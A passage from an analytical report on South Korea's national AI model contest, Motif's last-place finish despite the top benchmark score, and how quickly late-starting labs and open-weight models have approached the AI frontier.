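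Motif may also have trained for the kinds of task in the index. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and supplies data and training methods to improve them, announced on LinkedIn that it had been the only data partner for Motif 3. In *Rivals Say It Is Motif's Turn to Answer* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), anonymous employees of rival teams said that such work can raise a score on chosen benchmarks and asked Motif to publish its results from before and after the partnership. Motif replied that the work was meant to improve agent performance and did not aim only at benchmark scores. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. That makes it less likely that the model trained on leaked answers, but practice on similar tasks can raise a model's score without any memorisation.

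Motif 3 was unusually strong on two tests, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, but targeting them would not explain its whole lead. With the Chinese models' average results on both, it would still have had 43.7 points, almost seven more than Solar Open 2. The rest of the lead could come from skill, from the decision to neglect Korean, or from preparation for the other tests, and four teams are too few to separate these explanations. The teams' conditions also differed, because Motif joined months after the others, who had already built a model for the first round. The contest does show that, with a budget and a cluster of this size, one team can end up six months behind the frontier and another more than eight.

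### What counts as a model of one's own

Motif got its place because the government disqualified Naver in a dispute over originality. NC AI finished last in the first round in January 2026, so the other four teams should have gone through. But Naver's model used encoders from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns images or sound into numbers the language model can process.

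Naver argued that it had developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the rules were unclear until after the teams had submitted their models, when the government decided that a team could copy a foreign design but had to train every component itself from freshly initialised parameters. Naver's entry failed that standard, though the decision doesn't show whether its language model was original. The government refused to reinstate Naver and held an extra contest for the empty place, which Motif won.

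The other dispute concerned the language model itself. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's first-round model, Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. As KoreaTechDesk reported, Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals passing through a network, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, this measure is

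cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of *a* as a vector. It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

A figure of 96.8% sounds damning, but LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive, and lists of positive numbers always have some similarity. Suppose that two long, unrelated lists both have mean m and standard deviation s. Their expected similarity is then roughly

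m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

If the entries in each list vary by 18% around their mean, the cosine similarity is 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or about 97%, even without copying. Upstage made the same objection in plainer terms. It also computed the Pearson correlation, which removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean first, and found no shared pattern. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism.

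Upstage's best evidence was the training logs and copies of the model saved during training, which it showed at a public session on 2 January. The prediction error started high and fell gradually, as expected with random initial parameters, whereas a model built on GLM would normally have started with a low error. Upstage also argued that only 0.0004% of the parameters matched GLM's, but this is weaker evidence because further training changes almost every parameter at least slightly. The ministry ordered another check before its January decision, and Upstage stayed in the contest.

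In the second round, two teams reused trained parameters from their own models. LG upcycled an existing model, and Upstage copied about 2.3% of Solar Open 2's parameters from its predecessor, the only ones that still fitted the new design.

### Last place with the best benchmark score

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25, and Kim Mi-jung gives the full results:

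| Component (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAII (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean state benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert review (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI professionals (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The Korean benchmark, from the National Information Society Agency, covers mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, the Korean language and following instructions. According to *Detailed Second-Round Results Published* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026), ten outside experts from industry, universities and research institutes reviewed each team's technology, results, plans and likely wider impact. The other judges were 49 AI professionals, all heads of AI startups, and 185 members of the public.

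Each model's AAII points are roughly its index score divided by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a lead of about four points. Even Claude Opus 5, which scored 63.1 on the index, would have earned only about 16 of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have had 78.9 points in total and LG 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated.

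The user tests were just as decisive. Without them, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG would have come last with 50.1. The votes of either user group were enough to eliminate Motif. The ministry was right that the public's votes did not affect the outcome, because Motif would still have come last without them. It would also have come last without the AI professionals' votes, though only 0.3 points behind LG.

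It is hard to tell why users liked Motif 3 less. Kan and colleagues point out that the tests were not blind, so famous names may have helped the larger companies. Poor Korean is another likely cause, although Motif trailed the leader by only 0.7 points on the state benchmark, where Korean is one of seven areas. A clumsy interface can also lower a good model's ratings. Kan and colleagues also heard that some of the experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad. This concern is odd because the contest requires teams to release their technology openly.

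### The objection and the third round

Motif first accepted the result but objected nine days later (Yoo, 2026, *Motif Reverses Its Acceptance After Nine Days*). It wanted the detailed scores, the reasoning behind the expert reviews, and an explanation of how the best model on a global index could finish last. It said it did not want its place back and would not enter the third round. The ministry answered that the project values practical use as well as performance, and that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them in advance (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry released all the scores the same day, with the other teams' consent.

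Motif then questioned the choice of reviewers. Rivals complained that Motif kept changing its target, but an employee of one rival team agreed that outsiders could not tell how the ministry had picked the reviewers or what they had based their marks on. On 10 September the agency that runs the contest dismissed the objection. *Motif's Objection Dismissed* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that the agency's notice gave no reasons and that the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately.

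The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had publicly questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. In *How to Run the Third Evaluation* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026), academics suggested a wider range of benchmarks and measurable standards of usability, such as response time and running cost. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, wanted to use the AAII only as a pass mark or limit it to 20% to 30% of the total score, so that teams would not spend public money optimising for a foreign leaderboard.

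The third round runs through the second half of 2026. The ministry planned to name two winners by the end of the year, but it now expects to choose them from Upstage, SK Telecom and LG in early 2027, according to *Upstage, LG and SKT Reach the Final Stage* (Park, 2026). The ministry is also planning a separate project to build a frontier model, and that project could absorb or replace the current one.

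## How long did other late starters take?

Motif took eighteen months from its founding to build a model about six months behind the frontier. Other developers that started late, or started again, took from eight months to more than three years, and some have not come that close yet. In the table, a developer has reached this point once its backward lag falls to about six months or less on a broad index (the ECI for 2024 and 2025, the AAII for 2026). The exception is Amazon's Ergo, for which the evidence comes from Amazon's own tests.

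| Developer | Start | First own model | First model within about six months | Months taken | Staff | Money | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Feb 2025 | June 2025 | Motif 3, Aug 2026 | 18 | About 30 | $17 million raised, plus state processors | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Nov 2023 | R1, Jan 2025 | 18 | About 200 | $5.6 million for one training run; total unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
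| Moonshot | March 2023 | Oct 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026, or earlier | 40 at most | Unknown | Over $1 billion raised | Unknown |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Sept 2023 | Large 2, July 2024 | 15 | Unknown | Over €1 billion raised by then | Unknown |
| Arcee | 2023 | 2025 | None | – | About 30 | About $20 million for its Trinity models | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| xAI | July 2023 | Nov 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 24 | 4,610 (Jan 2026) | $42.7 billion raised (Jan 2026) | Unknown |
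| Meta, after its restart | Aug 2025 | April 2026 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 8 | Unknown | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, plus data centres | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Feb 2025 | July 2026 | None | – | Unknown | $2 billion first round | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Amazon | 2023 | 2023 | Ergo, Dec 2026 | About 44 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The compute figures are estimates based on the same rule of thumb as before. The start dates are legal founding dates, which are an imprecise measure of when the work began because most of these companies started with people who had built language models elsewhere.

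### Labs with moderate means

DeepSeek took as long as Motif. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in July 2023, and in December 2024 it was still almost a year behind the frontier on the ECI. It then released V3 and, on 20 January 2025, R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 was only about two months behind the frontier. It came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview.

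DeepSeek pretrained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to a little over three times the compute of Motif 3. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the training run at 2.8 million processor-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That sum, often quoted as the price of catching up, leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of hardware. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors before DeepSeek existed. Their combined peak speed is nearly twice that of Motif's 768 B200s.

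Moonshot, another Chinese startup, was slower. It released Kimi K3 40 months after its founding, and the model was about three months behind the frontier on the AAII and six on the ECI. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluator Arena's front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Moonshot took at most 40 months to get within six months of the frontier, and it probably got there earlier, in the spring of 2026, with Kimi K2.6. That model seems to score slightly above GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, on version 4.1.1 of the AAII.

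Mistral was the fastest of the newly founded labs, but it later fell further behind. Large 2, released fifteen months after the company's founding, was less than five months behind the frontier on the ECI. By February 2026, Mistral was nearly eighteen months behind. In October it released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* that Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors.

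Mistral used 4,000 processors for two months, or about 5.8 million processor-hours, twice what Motif's whole cluster could supply in five months. That much computing would cost about $29 million at the $5 per processor-hour assumed for Motif. If each processor has the peak speed of a B200 and utilisation was 20% to 40%, the run used 0.9–1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten to twenty times as much as Motif 3.

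Mistral's Large 4 was respectable but, by a rough estimate, about seven months behind the frontier when it came out. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Artificial Analysis gave it 38 on the version of its index then in use, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. That version has no published history of records, but its scores can be roughly converted to version 4.1.1 using two models scored on both. Motif 3 apparently scored 33.6 on the version used for Large 4 and 47 on version 4.1.1, while Claude Opus 5 scored 51 and 63.1. Interpolating between them converts Large 4's 38 to about 51, a level the frontier passed between 17 February and 5 March 2026.

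Mistral's Large 4 scored 59.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9% and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 at 69.5% (Amazon, 2026). These results don't support Mistral's claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding. Amazon was promoting a rival model, which it ranked second, but it had no obvious reason to favour the Chinese models over the French one.

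Arcee, an American startup, is the closest match to Motif in size. It had about 30 employees when it released Trinity Large in January 2026, and it put the cost of the whole Trinity family at about $20 million. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). It took a third more compute than Motif 3, with nearly the same number of active parameters. Arcee worked with Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, which both have co-authors on the report.

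The two teams also ran into some of the same problems. Arcee's first attempts at the large model had unstable routers. The usual remedy gives each expert a bias, then raises it for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones by a fixed amount after every training step. Because the amount never shrinks, the biases keep overshooting. Arcee made the correction proportional to the imbalance, capped it and smoothed it over several steps. It also tried tokens that span several words, like those Motif uses. English text then needed about 29% fewer tokens, but Arcee could not reproduce a matching gain in the model's performance at the scale it tested, and it went back to ordinary tokens.

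Arcee had similar staff, money and compute but did not get as far. When Motif released its preview in July 2026, Arcee's models scored below Thinking Machines' Inkling on the AAII, so they were more than seven months behind.

### Late starters with very large means

Meta made the quickest return in the table. It was about five months behind the frontier in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. After the disappointing Llama 4, the gap was more than nineteen months by February 2026. In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dated the start of a "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months earlier, in August 2025.

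Meta released Muse Spark, the first product of the overhaul, in April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's own figures gave the model 52 points on an index where the leaders had 57. The numbers match version 4.0 of the AAII. When that version appeared in January, no model scored above 50, so Muse Spark was at most about three months behind. Meta had closed a gap of more than a year and a half in eight months of work.

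Meta started with years of experience from developing Llama. It also paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new effort. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. The site has about 500 times the power capacity of Motif's cluster, though Meta has not said what share of it Muse Wonder used.

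By September Meta had almost caught up with the leaders. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the version of the index then in use, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta was further behind on version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the later and stronger Muse Wonder 44 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58. Muse Wonder does well in office automation, and its larger version, Muse Wonder Full, leads on GDP.pdf, another knowledge-work test. The version 5 scores support what a Meta employee told Axios in August, that the company still felt behind the frontier labs.

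Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, and the company reportedly built its first model, Grok-1, in four months (Zou, *xAI*). Grok 3 followed in February 2025 and led Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was one month behind the frontier on the ECI. xAI therefore took 24 months to catch up, or 19 if Grok 3's lead on Chatbot Arena already counts as catching up.

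xAI had far more resources than Motif or DeepSeek. It used a cluster of about 200,000 processors for Grok 4. If all of them ran for three months at 30% utilisation, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 400 times the pretraining compute of Motif 3. These assumptions are generous, and much of the work was reinforcement learning, which the table's figures for other labs exclude. The head count of 4,610 probably includes staff of the social network X, which xAI acquired in March 2025.

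xAI did not stay at the front either. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* describes both companies as "long stuck in AI's second tier" before the summer of 2026. By then Musk had folded xAI into SpaceX and agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the AAII in August.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025, the same month Moreh spun off Motif. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, a day after Motif's preview. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which comes to about eleven times Motif 3's pretraining compute. Thinking Machines also had over a hundred times Motif's funding, yet Inkling scored three points lower on the AAII than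 Motif's preview.

The comparison was not quite equal, because Inkling's training data included images, audio and video as well as text, and the AAII gives little or no credit for most of that. Thinking Machines wanted a broad model that its customers could adapt, and it said at launch that Inkling was not the strongest available. Its next model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 on version 5 of the index in November, up 18 points from Inkling Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Inkling 2 Small scored somewhat below GPT-5.5, a model from late April, on all four tests for which Amazon published comparisons. Thinking Machines was thus a little more than six months behind at best, 21 months after its launch.

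Amazon took the longest. It announced its first general-purpose models, called Titan, in April 2023, and the Nova family followed in late 2024. Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is the first that seems to belong within six months of the frontier. The best evidence is a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses that the company kept out of training:

| Model | Released | Score on Amazon's held-out tasks |
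|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.8 |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Autumn 2026 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 55.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 40.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 39.4 |

Ergo scores between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which puts its lag between three and seven months. Amazon chose the tasks and trained Ergo for this kind of work, so Ergo should do well on them. Its results on public benchmarks vary a lot. Amazon reports that Ergo beats Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, 74.2% to 71.3%, but on a benchmark of scientific work in the command line it scores 21.3% to GPT-6 Astra's 67.9%.

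### What the money bought

Well-funded developers did not reliably reach the mark sooner. Meta took 8 months, xAI took 24 and Amazon took 44, while Thinking Machines is still just short of it. Motif and DeepSeek took 18 months each, Mistral took 15, and Moonshot took at most 40. The fastest and slowest, Meta and Amazon, are both among the richest companies in the world, but there are too few cases for a proper correlation.

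Rich labs do not clearly get closer to the frontier in the end. Artificial Analysis gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on version 5 of its index, two more than Muse Wonder. DeepSeek's two-month lag in January 2025 was nearly as short as xAI's best. But Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, so it is a stretch to call its budget moderate. Motif and Arcee, which have much smaller budgets, have stayed at least five or six months behind.

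The rich labs could afford to try again after falling behind. Meta fell nineteen months behind, then rebuilt its laboratory and released four Muse Spark models in five months. Musk's company also recovered. For a lab like Motif, one failed training run might have used up all its state support.

Larger models may also have benefits that don't show up in a benchmark average. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. At a given score on the targeted tasks, the newer model did better on the untargeted ones than the older model's trend would predict. Meta thinks this is because post-training gains carry over better when the underlying model is larger and stronger. Meta is an interested party and compared only two of its own models, but if it is right, a small lab can match a rich one on the usual tests and still be weaker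 on tasks it did not target in post-training.

### National efforts outside South Korea

No other national programme has produced a result like Motif's. Independent scores for individual models from India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Australia are hard to find, but Mistral's scores give an upper limit. Downing reported that in October 2026 Mistral's Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in Artificial Analysis's tests. Any model from those six countries that Artificial Analysis had tested must therefore have scored below 38 and been more than about seven months behind. Many are probably much further behind.

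Most late starters had goals that don't require a record score. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, writes that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off.

Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with open training data and coverage of more than a thousand languages. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all active, and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times as much as Motif 3, so a shortage of pretraining compute can't explain why Apertus fell short of the frontier.

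India's government supports Sarvam AI with subsidised processors. In February 2026 the company released models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch and meant mainly for Indian languages. Japan's National Institute of Informatics led an open project that finished a 172-billion-parameter model in December 2024. The institute reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, two years after ChatGPT made GPT-3.5 famous.

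The United Arab Emirates was once closer to the leading developers. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, and in early tests the model performed somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would mean a lag of six to nine months. The institute then concentrated on smaller models that are cheap to run.

British and Australian developers have published even less that can be compared on a common scale. In June 2026 Cosine, a London startup, announced Lumen Sovereign, a model it wants to train on the publicly funded supercomputer Isambard-AI, so there was nothing to test yet. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and eight other firms had signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model. In Australia, Trellis Data launched the 220-billion-parameter Agentaus 1 and said that it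 ranked 43rd in the world. The company did not name the benchmark, according to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*, so the claim is very weak evidence.

Some buyers of "sovereign" AI skip pretraining or hire someone else to do it. In September 2026, Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model that the Chinese company MiniMax had built. Hong Kong's Votee AI spent about $250,000 on a Cantonese model. At $5 per processor-hour, that buys 50,000 hours, at most a sixth of what Motif needed for pretraining alone. Votee's founder, Pak-Sun Ting, told Gordon that governments do not need the most powerful models, which is surely true for a police force that wants transcripts in Cantonese.

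### The labs nobody hears about

The seven successes in the first table took a median of 18 months. That is not a reliable estimate of how long a competent new lab needs, since most of these labs are famous because they succeeded. A startup that spends $15 million on a mediocre model usually gets no press coverage and is left out of tables like this one.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a share p of all labs succeed, that everyone hears about the successes, and that people hear about a share q of the failures. Among the labs people have heard of, the share of successes is then

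observed success rate = p / (p + q(1 − p))

If one lab in ten succeeds, and people hear of every success but only one failure in ten, the observed success rate is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 53%. If q, the share of failures people hear about, is still one in ten, the seven successes among nine labs in the table would fit a true success rate of only about 26%. The value of q is invented, since nobody has counted the failures.

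The median also leaves out labs that are still trying. If Arcee and Thinking Machines need longer than 24 months, the median for all nine labs is 24 months instead of 18. Adding Motif's three Korean rivals and the programmes in India, Japan, the Emirates, Switzerland and Australia makes 17 developers, of which seven have caught up. Because that is fewer than half, the median time for the whole group is unknown. It is fair to object that Apertus, the Swiss model, was never meant to catch up, but a lab might have described its aims differently if its model had done better.

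South Korea's contest offers the cleanest sample, because the government picked the teams before anyone knew how they would do. Of the four teams that finished the second round, one came within six months of the frontier. With only four teams, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1% to 81%. All four had also passed a selection to get there and had processors and data from the state, so a lab picked at random would probably have worse odds. Motif's eighteen months therefore looks like a good outcome for a national programme rather than the expected one.

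### A historical comparison: GPT-3

Catching up took longer at the start of the decade. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the pretraining compute of Motif 3. Other developers then took this long to produce models of similar size:

- Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters, after 11 months.
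- Naver, the company that South Korea later disqualified from its contest, announced the Korean model HyperCLOVA after 12 months.
- The Israeli startup AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 after 14 months.
- Meta released OPT-175B after 23 months.
- BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM after 25 months. It used a French public supercomputer and covered 46 languages.

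Size did not guarantee quality. Huawei's team trained its largest model on only about 40 billion tokens, far too few for 200 billion parameters. If we count only models of roughly comparable quality, the lag was probably 14 months to two years. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, and Motif 3 reached the level of models that were about six months old.

These figures measure time since the leader's release, so they can be compared with the backward lags but not with the months since founding. Part of the delay after GPT-3 was due to a lack of interest, as few organisations in 2020 believed that a model of that size was worth the money. Meta began training OPT-175B only in late 2021, and the training took a few months, much as it did for Motif five years later.

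## How far behind are the best followers, and is the gap closing?

Motif 3 was about six months behind the frontier on the AAII, but other followers were closer. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from larger Chinese labs such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and published estimates of their backward lag range from about six weeks to seven months. A fair range for the end of 2026 is three to seven months. Since 2024 the gap has shrunk on the AAII but not on the ECI.

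### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind closed ones on average since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each level of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open one to reach it. The capability gap averaged 7 ECI points but varied a lot. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

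For a second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of that model. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch's significance test is generous to open models. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the earlier record holder in at least 5% of the refits. An open model could therefore count as having caught up even if it was very probably weaker. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the record holder's, the lag would have been six months.

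This also explains most of an apparent contradiction. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so one would expect a gap of 8 points to mean a lag of

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

and not four. The 5% rule accounts for two of the three missing months. In effect, it lets a follower fall short by about 2.3 points, which is two months of frontier progress.

The third month probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first model to score at least as high, on 18 November 2025. A line fitted through all the records reaches Kimi K2.6's score in late August 2025, which gives a gap of more than seven months.

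Epoch AI also compared countries, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average is twice the October estimate for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that the country comparison uses a stricter rule, counting two models as equal only if they are within one ECI point of each other. Another is that Llama, which briefly closed the open-weight gap in 2024, is American.

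### Kimi K3's lag, calculated several ways

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the company's own tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of the three models was 49 days old, so on these results Kimi K3 had almost no lag. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test agent work or vision, and none covers long documents, cybersecurity or biology.

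The two broad indexes give longer lags, in months:

| Method | AAII | ECI (preliminary score) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frontier models | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Interpolation between those models | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Fitted trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |

On the AAII, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Switching the index changes the estimated lag by more than three months, while using a fitted line instead of neighbouring models changes it by about one month.

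scaling01 had to calculate the ECI score of 155.5 from the few results available in the first days. By September, Epoch AI had more results and put Kimi K3 at 157.3. That is still between the same two models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months stands. Epoch's trend line crosses 157.3 around 10 February 2026, which shortens the lag by fitted line to 5.1 months. The September score is the better one to use because it rests on more tests.

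scaling01 also estimated a forward lag, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, which converts to an ECI of roughly 161. The trend line for the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's official launch, with a 90% band from about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own line is steeper and gets there on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, the two forecasts come to 7.7 and 5.3 months.

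Both forecasts use the preliminary score. With Epoch's later score, Moonshot would have 3.7 points left to gain, which would take about three months at its usual pace of 13.8 points a year, so the forecast would be for late October 2026. Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, but Epoch's September data predates it, so we can't tell from that data whether it reached 161.

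### Why the estimates disagree

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, shows how much depends on the tests, because several groups measured it:

- On the AAII, a calculation by the pseudonymous programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches it with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old.
- The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found it level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks and with the older Claude Opus 4.5 on longer exercises, so four to seven months behind.
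- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.
- On the ECI, the frontier passed its score with Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier. Epoch's trend line makes it 8.6 months.

The AAII, with its emphasis on agent tasks and coding, gives the shortest lag here, as it did for Kimi K3.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. yaroslavvb and scaling01 measure it on the day a follower releases a model, when it is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until the next open model sets a record, and Epoch's day-by-day average includes these waits. She Zongming (2026), in *Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models*, describes such a stretch after Kimi K3, when Chinese labs mostly released small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. If Kimi K3 had remained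 the best open model until 23 October, its lag would have grown from 4.4 months to 7.6, counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. The real figure may be lower, since other open models appeared in that period.

All these estimates use release dates, but leaders often finish a model long before they release it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the true gap. That may be right, but long delays are not new, so they don't explain why the gap would look smaller now than in 2023.

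### Is the gap closing?

The best evidence for a closing gap is yaroslavvb's series, which covers the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model on version 4.1 of the AAII. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and rose to 3.4 months in June.

The peak is doubtful, though. Version 4.1 uses tests that are hard for 2026 models, so older models all score near the bottom and their order is unreliable, as yaroslavvb warns. The series puts DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores more than six points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the frontier didn't pass DeepSeek-V3's level until September 2024. That would make its lag about 3.5 months instead of ten.

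The history looks different on the ECI as a whole. The next table uses Epoch's September scores for open-weight models that set a record among open models. The gap is how far each model scored below the best model of any kind on its release date, and the lag comes from Epoch's trend line.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
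| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sept 2025 | 145.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
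| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

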